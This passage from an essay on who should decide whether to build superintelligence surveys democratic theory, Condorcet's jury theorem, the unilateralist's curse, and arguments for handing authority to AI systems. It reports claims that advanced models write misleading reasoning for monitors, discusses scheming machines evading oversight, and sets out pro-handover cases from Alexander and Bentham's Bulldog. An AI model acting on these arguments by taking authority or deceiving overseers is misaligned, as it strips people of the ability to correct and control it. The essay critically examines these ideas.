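Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone's interests matter equally, but that people who share a society disagree about how to advance them. Everyone's judgement is fallible, and people's own circumstances tend to shape how they see the common good. A group that decides alone will therefore probably favour itself, often without noticing. People also have an interest in others recognising them as equals. Christiano concludes that when a society needs a common decision, each member should have an equal say in it, because this treats people as equals in a way that everyone can see.

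On this argument, a lab that decides for everyone wrongs them even if it decides well, because it counts only its own executives' judgement. Sam Altman seems to have recognised this objection in 2016. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls him telling the New Yorker that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. He said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI never created the board.

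Truthdig calls the situation tyranny and says the public would probably end the whole enterprise if given a vote. The argument from equality doesn't depend on whether that prediction is right. People who want a vote only because they expect to win it don't hold Christiano's view, which would also require them to respect a vote to go ahead, at least within whatever limits protect a minority from the majority.

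David Estlund, whose "expert/boss fallacy" counted against the labs, also challenges egalitarians by asking why, if fairness is what matters, we shouldn't toss a coin, which gives both sides the same chance. Christiano can answer that a coin toss takes no account of anyone's judgement, while people want theirs to count. But they presumably want it to count partly because they think it's worth something, so the argument depends on at least a modest belief in ordinary people's judgement.

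Christiano also restricts his argument to what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are tied up with nearly all of everyone else's. A country is close to that, but he doubts that humanity as a whole is. So his argument gives Americans a strong claim against OpenAI and Anthropic, but Indonesians a much weaker one. A machine that escaped control would tie everyone's interests together in one respect, but that isn't enough to make a common world. For people outside the United States, the all-affected principle is probably the better argument.

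### Do many people judge better than a few?

The oldest mathematical case for majority rule comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. Suppose also that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then a majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

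P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

Here p is each voter's chance of being right, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. If p is 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If p is 0.45, this falls to about 16%, because a large electorate magnifies voters' tendency to be wrong as well as their tendency to be right.

| Independent voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
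|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 101 | 0.55 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.55 | 99.9% |
| 101 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 1,001 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.70 | 92% |

These figures depend on voters making their mistakes independently. If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. In a more realistic case, the public evidence is sound 80% of the time, and each voter then has a 60% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time, a reassuring but misleading demonstration is in circulation, and each voter's chance drops to 35%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 is now right about 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more voters barely helps, and even a billion would be right only 80% of the time, because the majority would almost certainly be wrong whenever the misleading demonstration was circulating.

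Experts can share errors too. Sources inside the labs have said that the most advanced models sometimes write misleading reasoning for the people who monitor them. If so, every lab that relies on reading that reasoning could be misled at the same time.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem almost never hold in real life, though weaker versions exist, and that supporters of rule by experts can use the same mathematics. A majority of eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time is more likely to be right than a majority of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, and it takes about 200 such voters to match the experts. Using the theorem to choose between experts and the public therefore requires evidence about how competent each group is and how far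 its errors overlap.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, puts more weight on how people differ. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' variety as well as their individual ability, and that including more people is the simplest way to get variety. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury slowly talks itself out of convicting a teenager of murder. No single juror could have put the whole case together, but one who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and an old man has noticed the marks that glasses leave on a witness's nose.

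She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem-solver improves a proposed solution until they get stuck. The most able solvers often think alike and get stuck in the same places, while members of a randomly chosen group get stuck in different places and can improve on one another's solutions. Under certain demanding conditions, the random group therefore beats the top performers. Everyone must be reasonably competent, and whenever the group hasn't reached the best solution, somebody in the pool must be able to improve on the current one. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that these assumptions more or less contain the conclusion, so the theorem reveals little about real groups.

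The model also assumes that everyone agrees about what counts as an improvement. This assumption causes more trouble for superintelligence, because some people would trade a little safety for faster cures and others wouldn't. Steingrüber and Baum identify a related tension. The jury theorem requires a correct answer, but one of the usual reasons for letting the public choose is that nobody can be sure that moral questions have one.

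Dahl distinguishes estimating a risk from deciding whether to run it. Experts are probably more likely to get the estimate right, and neither theorem applies very well to the decision. Landemore's argument is most useful for a task between the two, imagining what could go wrong. Lab engineers have similar training and often live in the same city, so they could all miss a danger that a nurse, a police officer or a union organiser might see. This supports a varied group that talks to experts, such as a citizens' assembly, more than it supports a referendum. How well ordinary people perform in such groups is an empirical question.

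### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem that arises even if everyone involved is intelligent and means well. Suppose that five labs have each built a similar system, and that it is in fact too dangerous to launch. Each lab examines it carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and a lab that judges it safe will launch. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab launches is

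1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With ten labs it is 65%. The most optimistic lab makes the decision for everyone, and on average the most optimistic lab is the one with the largest error in that direction. If the five labs voted instead, a bad launch would need at least three of them to be wrong at once:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

Changing only who may act therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 41% to less than 1%, with the same labs, evidence and judgement. A wrong launch might not matter much if the maker could recall the product, but it may be impossible to recall a superintelligence. If the labs wrongly wait, they can usually correct the mistake the following year.

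Shared error weakens this result as well. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five labs get it wrong because they rely on the same faulty safety test, and that each lab's overall error rate is still 10%. The chance that at least one launches falls to about 28%, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from under 1% to about 5%. Voting still helps a lot, though less than before, and outsiders who test the system differently become more valuable.

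Besides a vote, Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each party talk to the others, or discount its own optimism because the most optimistic party will act. With five labs, though, each would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's risk back to 10%. The curse also works in reverse. If any one of the five could block a launch, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, they would block 41% of safe systems. Giving everybody a veto is therefore not obviously wise. Even if a mistaken block were corrected a year later, people who are ill might not live to benefit.

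The most serious objection to using this argument to support public decision is that it doesn't require the public. Five lab chief executives voting among themselves would get the whole benefit. But the model assumes that all five want what is best for everyone, and in reality the labs' profits and selective hiring make them likely to err in the same direction. A majority vote among them protects the public against one reckless lab, but not against a mistaken assumption they all share. People outside the industry therefore have to hold some of the votes, and the arguments about equality and affected interests are needed to decide which people.

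### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to stop the labs from deciding separately is the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

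The signatories were an unusual mix. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, an adviser to the Pope and five Nobel laureates also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no previous open letter on AI safety had attracted a broader group. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the newsletter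 was published, and the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 in 2026.

The two conditions correspond fairly closely to the difference between being correct and having the right to decide. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe, and the public would judge whether they want it. Both would have to agree before the prohibition was lifted, so a safe superintelligence that people didn't want would stay forbidden, as would a popular one that scientists thought they couldn't control. This also guards against the unilateralist's curse, since no single lab's confidence would be enough to go ahead.

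The Statement is a single sentence, so it leaves out much of the detail. Nobody has specified what share of which scientists makes a consensus, or how to measure buy-in. It also isn't clear whose buy-in counts. The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement, but Americans are about 4% of the relevant public under the all-affected principle. It is even a little uncertain what would be prohibited. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes the letter's own, stricter wording, which requires AI to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A company's AI could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the letter's.

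Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball complained that any version specific enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". Ball has a point, because a real prohibition would need inspectors, penalties and some way to deal with countries that refused to join, and many of those 134,015 people might have balked at the details. The first condition is also a problem, because scientists may not be able to agree that a system is controllable until someone has built something close to it. Whoever got permission to do that research would have a great deal of power.

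In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, another critic called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Russell, who supports the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That understates the Statement's second condition, which requires public support. A regulator who demands proof that a bridge will stand doesn't also require that the town want it.

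### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

All of this assumes that the public ought to decide about AI. In *Against Democratizing AI* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, makes the best-known case that people assume this too easily. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the demand has weak foundations, and that meeting it would duplicate existing institutions, take a lot of time and money, create new moral problems, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted it. He would rather make the agencies that already govern more democratic than create more opportunities to participate.

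The important argument against public participation in AI is Himmelreich's claim that AI gives no grounds for it. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out this argument before replying to it. Participation is expensive and slow, and it may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives, or drew them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI itself does any of these. He argues that software that helps a judge pass sentence is coercive only because courts already were, and that if an algorithm has effects throughout society, they come from underlying social structures.

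Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it, and that this is itself a kind of coercion. This is a rather broad use of the word, since it would also make the electricity grid coercive. They are more persuasive when they argue that nobody can neatly separate a technology's effects from those of the surrounding society.

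No stretching is necessary for superintelligence. If it works as its makers hope, it will change almost every job and institution, and if it fails as some of them fear, it may kill people who never used it. Those effects would come from the machine, not from an existing structure. So Himmelreich's argument may well be right about a bank's loan software and still leave the case for a vote on superintelligence largely intact.

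His complaint about duplication is stronger. Legislatures already exist, and people who want the public to decide should explain why it shouldn't do so through Congress before they design something new. But no institution currently decides whether a lab may build superintelligence, and the American review begins only after a model is finished. Asking citizens about every design choice in every AI system would be ruinously expensive, but they would need to answer very few questions to decide whether to build superintelligence, and perhaps how far to go.

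Some enthusiasts for participation share his impatience with its shallow forms. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that people who take part in designing an AI system can rarely refuse it. They use a ladder that the planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On its lowest rungs, officials manipulate citizens; on the middle rungs, officials consult citizens but can ignore their answers; and at the top, citizens hold at least part of the power to decide. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) also uses the ladder, and cites findings that AI companies rarely get beyond informing or consulting people. Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 Americans belongs on a middle rung, because the company decided what to do with their answers.

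*Democratising AI* (2023) ranks public control over AI governance above three other meanings of the phrase, namely wider use, wider development and shared profits. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but grants that democratization may have real drawbacks.

### Who chooses the machine's values?

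Steingrüber and Baum consider a related question, whether experts in ethics or the people who will live with an AI system should choose the values it follows. They find the case for the public less secure than its supporters tend to think. Many of their reasons also apply to the decision about whether machine intelligence should overtake human judgement, so they are a useful test of the case for making that decision publicly.

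They think the most promising argument for the public concerns coercion. Imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy you meat because its designers disapprove of it. The designers have imposed their values on you, and since nobody can prove those values correct, the designers need some other justification, such as your having had a say. For this to favour the public over the experts, four things must be true. The refusal must be able to coerce you, the coercion must be unjustified, a democratic procedure must be able to justify it, and the experts must be unable to avoid the problem.

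Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. You can buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant, so the refusal coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. Experts could prevent coercion just by keeping several systems with different values available.

That works for shopping assistants but not for the decision to build superintelligence, because people who dislike the result can't opt out of it. The remedy may even backfire, because several labs could each make an irreversible mistake, and the 41% in the earlier example came from having five. Several independent superintelligences would spare people from depending on one company's values, but building them would worsen the unilateralist's curse unless the labs answer to a common decision about when to launch.

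Two of their other objections are harder to answer. First, people with deep moral disagreements may agree on very little, so a democratic procedure might produce rules too thin to govern a powerful system. This is less worrying for a yes-or-no decision than for a whole code of values. Second, someone has to decide who votes, on what question and by what majority before any vote is held, and some people could reasonably reject those rules. Every democracy has this problem, and most accept it because their rules are old and familiar. The rules for a worldwide vote on superintelligence would be new.

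Steingrüber and Baum also raise the possibility of doing without the vote. Philosophers have proposed a rule for acting when you aren't sure which moral theory is right, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. You weight each theory by how likely it is to be correct, score each option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose a launch scores +10 under one theory and −100 under another, and not launching scores zero under both. If you give the theories weights of 60% and 40%, the launch totals 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so you don't launch. If the weights are 95% and 5%, it totals 9.5 − 5 = +4.5, so you do.

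A machine could easily do the arithmetic for any number of theories. But the answer depends almost entirely on the weights and on how one theory's points compare with another's, and people disagree about both for the same reasons they disagreed about the launch. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses of AI, but leave open who should decide which parts.

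## The case for letting machines decide where they judge better

The basic argument for handing decisions to machines is that if somebody builds an AI system that knows more than the experts and is fairer than the electorate, letting it decide might serve people better than leaving decisions to either group. Most supporters of handover have in mind a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the faults of today's chatbots don't refute their argument. Many of them favour handover because they care about human welfare.

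The argument often begins with cars. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that supporters say people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. They also think it is irrational, or even unethical, to refuse AI control over curing diseases and preventing disasters once it demonstrably does these things better than any person. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and much of politics is about choosing goals.

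### Alexander's five versions

Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued for keeping careful labs ahead, defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that people might automate, as they have automated others. His five versions range from an elected AI president to an AI that people ask to arrange the world.

Voters who elect an AI president keep a great deal of power. They choose the machine, and if they dislike the results they can replace it at the next election with another machine or a human. A handover gives a machine lasting authority, so electing an AI president hardly counts as one while voters can still remove it. But removing it may be hard, because a machine that governs better than any human could probably also campaign better than any human.

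In the last version, which Alexander calls "God", people decide only once. When they are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", and from then on they have only the power it chooses to leave them. Teslo (2026), who quotes the passage in *Handing over humanity*, takes this to be the version Alexander favours, but allows that this may be a misreading. Someone could willingly vote for an AI president and still find this last version appalling.

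### AIs that reflect on ethics

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in detail for handing most high-stakes decisions to such AIs. The blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI.

The essay's main claim is that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. No moral aim guided human evolution, but designers can set out to build a compassionate and honest machine, so there is less of a limit on how good it could become. A superintelligent machine would also be better at hard practical problems, such as stopping a small group with advanced technology from threatening everyone else. If technology advances very quickly, some decisions may be needed faster than any human can make them.

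Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to change their values when they meet good moral arguments, and worries about machines locking in today's beliefs. A machine built in 1700 to preserve the values of its day might still be defending slavery.

Much of the case rests on guesses about how much value is at stake. The essay compares three futures. In the first, moral questions have correct answers, and AIs find them and organise the world accordingly. In the second, there are no correct answers, so AIs follow a compromise among the theories that people would accept after careful reflection, giving each theory a share of the votes as in a parliament. In the third, humans stay in control and, much as now, nobody organises the world according to any moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the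 value of the second.

So if the best future is worth 100, human control is worth less than 1. Suppose that a failed handover is worth 0, and that p is the chance that a handover leads to the best future. Even if we value human control at a full 1, handover has the higher expected value whenever

100p > 1

which is true of any p above 1%. This calculation would favour handing the world to a machine with a 98% chance of failing. But if a failed handover would be as bad as a successful one is good, at −100, the condition becomes 100p − 100(1 − p) > 1, and p has to exceed 50.5%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how bad failure would be, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

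Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and would require AIs to pass several tests first. People would need strong evidence that the AIs weren't secretly scheming. The AIs would have to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They would also have to run something less important first, such as a company, and spend time advising the humans who make high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that current AIs lack stable preferences, so they would fail.

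The philosophy test would be difficult to apply. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but also points out that philosophers who spend their lives on the most important moral questions still disagree about them. One such question is whether to judge a population by its total welfare, or to count an extra happy life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. A world that is ideal by one of these standards could be nearly worthless, or even bad, by the other. If a machine gave an answer, people who couldn't settle the question themselves would struggle to tell whether it was right.

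The essay has several replies to the worry that handing control to AIs would disenfranchise humans. Voters already hand power to elected representatives, and each generation eventually hands society to the next without deciding to. If AIs have interests of their own, governments could give them political rights, and they might be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Alternatively, humans could keep control of the resources near Earth while AIs direct those in distant space. On some views, the quality of a government's decisions matters more than who makes them.

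The comparison with representatives overlooks that voters can replace their representatives at the next election. Giving AIs political rights is a problem because companies can copy them. If every copy had a vote, a company running 200 million copies of one model would have more votes than were cast in the 2024 American presidential election. Dividing up space between humans and AIs would leave humans with more, but only if the AIs respected the boundary, which humans could hardly enforce against much more capable machines.

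| Arrangement | Who describes it | What power humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Elected AI president | Alexander | They choose the president and can vote it out |
| AIs advise on high-stakes decisions for a trial period | Bentham's Bulldog | They make the decisions and can ignore the advice |
| AIs receive political rights | Bentham's Bulldog | They keep their votes, but a shrinking share of the total |
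| AIs direct distant space | Bentham's Bulldog | They control nearby resources while the AIs honour the deal |
| AI arranges the world as it sees fit | Alexander | They have whatever the AI leaves them |

### A temporary handover

Some people have in mind a smaller handover that might last only as long as an emergency. AIs would make the decisions needed to get through a period of dangerously rapid progress. They would use cautious methods, ask people about their values, and leave larger matters, such as what to do with the rest of space, for later. They might slow AI development, because they could be better than humans at negotiating agreements between rivals. Afterwards they might hand the decisions back, so governments should keep their institutions in place.

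Handing power to machines for a single emergency is easier to defend than handing it over permanently, because they only have to be better at handling that emergency. But keeping the institutions isn't enough to make the handover reversible. People learn to make difficult decisions by making them, and an official who spends ten years approving an AI's proposals gets little practice at forming a plan and carrying it out under pressure. While the AI was doing well, few people would notice the loss of skill, and paying officials to practise would look like a waste of money. A country that wanted to be able to take power back would have to pay for that practice anyway.

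### Ball, Teslo and Zhou against handover

Dean Ball, who called the Statement on Superintelligence silly, is also a prominent opponent of handover. He now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which published his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) on 18 November with a note that the views were his own. The essay adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, and its title refers to the AI industry's expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. He said he despised it.

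Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. Had they been told about today's systems five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen once machines are better than people at nearly everything. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people, society may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. He is right, though, that calling something inevitable doesn't justify it.

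Ruxandra Teslo met the same resignation in San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big labs told Teslo that he didn't want humanity to be permanently disempowered, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Supporters of handover want people to survive, unlike successionists, who accept that humans may disappear as long as something better replaces them. Teslo doesn't find that reassuring, and asks where most of humanity would consent to such a regime and what democracy would mean under it. Teslo also questions how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, which someone would have to do before Alexander's last version could begin.

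It isn't clear how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the estimate, so it is an impression and should carry less weight than a survey.

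Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects that even a perfectly benevolent machine would have no single human will to carry out, because every person and every society has competing wishes. No settlement can satisfy them all, so a permanent one would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. An AI told to arrange the world as it sees fit would have to choose those losers. Human governments also create losers, but the losers of one election can win the next. Zhou adds that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first. That suspicion is reasonable about people, but supporters of handover hope to build a machine without such interests, so this part of the argument depends on whether they can. Zhou also puts on record a refusal to consent, whatever happens.

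### When people can't check the ruler

Robert Dahl's case against guardianship relied partly on the shortcomings of actual experts. As Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardians could have. David Estlund's objection would still apply, because being correct would not by itself justify giving a machine authority over people.

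Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens when that assumption fails, Rost applies six tests to a superintelligence with limited authority, much less than Alexander's last version would give it. The tests are whether its power would be legitimate, whether it would answer for its actions, whether people could correct it or shut it down, whether they would be free from domination, whether it would stay within its proper role, and whether the arrangement would hold up under stress. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six.

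Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the machine within its role and making the arrangement resilient. Keeping it within its role would still take constant effort, because people would always have a reason to extend the powers of a machine that does every job better. The other two failures, on legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory. John Rawls holds that a legitimate government must justify its use of power with reasons that citizens can follow, and nobody may be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. By this standard, a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

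Supporters of handover can find a more promising argument in Joseph Raz, who thought an authority legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. You can trust a doctor in this way without understanding the medicine, as long as you can see that the patients recover. But Raz required people to be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, which becomes hard when the authority is far more capable than they are.

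Even a record that people can read proves less than one might expect. Suppose a machine has made n decisions without causing a disaster. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest disaster rate p that still fits this record is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 good decisions, the true rate of disaster could still be about 1% per decision. At that rate, a machine making 100 such decisions a year would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in the first year. The calculation assumes that the machine behaves the same way when more is at stake, and a scheming machine would not.

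Democracies give important powers to unelected bodies, such as central banks and constitutional courts. This works because a legislature can monitor such a body, judge its performance and take the power back. A superintelligence, though, would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. Rost finds that checks that are normally independent would then weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the machine. For example, an audit, a court and an off switch would all fail if nobody could tell when something was wrong.

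Rost sets a high standard, since a proposal that fails any one of the six tests can be rejected. Rost admits that existing unelected institutions don't pass all six perfectly. Supporters of handover could also propose that other AIs do the checking, but people would then have to know whether to trust those AIs. Better judgement is a good reason to give a machine a job as long as people can still assess the results and take the job back. Alexander's last version removes both conditions, and it also raises the question of whether voters could ever approve that on behalf of people who object.

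### Is any alternative stable?

If humans couldn't oversee a superintelligence, they might not be able to keep control of it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows of to handing control to AI would either fail or involve something worse, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have no better solution and hope somebody will find one later, perhaps with the AIs' help.

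Competition is one reason to expect alternatives to fail. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because doing so has been the best predictor of success. If that is right, a company that insists on human decisions will tend to lose to one that lets AI decide.

Boaz Barak, who also opposes handover, proposes using AIs to monitor and control other AIs. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that people would quickly lose control on the present path. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

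This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control. But a convincing plan may still be possible even though nobody has produced one yet, and Mowshowitz says he would welcome one. Handover might not be stable either, because if several labs handed over to different AIs, those AIs could become rivals too. Defending handover as the only option left also assumes that people will build superintelligence, and a public decision would first have to settle whether to build it.

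### The dispute over Anthropic in November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control, according to people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed during litigation, that summed up the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

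Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

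Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called governance by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said the coverage blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared governance by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He would also slow or stop some automation, for instance where it severely disrupted employment or where AI helped build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

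BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them are still consistent with his distinction, since software can make a safety-critical decision without governing anybody. The 2024 essay fits it less well, because deciding what an economy rewards is a large part of governing, although he was describing a possibility and not a plan. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said publicly, and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams doesn't believe the denial, and thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

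Anthropic's rivals had something to gain from the story. The company had made a record-setting stock market debut the week before, and many people in the industry thought it was in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the views Axios attributed to "top AI executives" were largely OpenAI's. OpenAI had made human control part of its public message, and *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) had announced an OpenAI team to study how a free society could preserve individual rights and agency. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills reports that some AI leaders also privately feared that talk of turning over decisions to AI would feed a public backlash against the whole industry.

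Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. He had a point about the overlap, since Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month and both companies sell systems that automate more and more work. But the rivals' motives don't show that the employees' views were misreported, and Amodei's denial covers only his own views. Both accounts could be true, since an opinion can be common among a company's staff without being its policy.

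## Whether a majority may accept the risk or give up control for everyone

Suppose the whole world votes on whether to launch a superintelligence. Everyone agrees that it has a 90% chance of bringing great benefits, such as cures for most diseases, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The vote is fair, voters understand the question, and 55% say yes. If five billion people voted, the 2.25 billion who said no now face the same 10% chance of death as those who said yes.

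The 10% figure is invented, but it is in line with many expert estimates according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Majorities routinely impose risks on minorities, such as when they set a speed limit or approve a nuclear power station. But no decent democracy lets 55% of its voters have one of the others killed, however useful that would be. The launch partly resembles both cases.

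### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians and many economists would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results for everybody. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, does this for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching whenever

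(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any x below about 97%. The launch in the example passes easily. To make up for a 10% risk, success would only have to raise life expectancy from 40 years to just over 44.

Most people value the thousandth extra year of life less than the tenth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But allowing for this caution, to the degree he takes from health economics, would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

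Adding up everyone's welfare can also favour great caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who maximises total welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an almost negligible risk of extinction, especially if the planner values the distant future nearly as much as the present.

A more basic objection is that the total leaves out who bears the risk. Adding up expected deaths would favour exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses this example to show how the method rules out a reasonable concern for fairness. Bostrom's method has a similar problem. He notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the sum is the same if the launch is certain to kill 820 million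 people chosen at random and everyone else enjoys the benefits. Hardly anyone would think 55% of voters could authorise that.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The comparison is useful for showing that refusing also does harm, since about 170,000 people die every day. But a surgical patient accepts the risk only for themselves, while a 55% majority would accept it for everyone else too.

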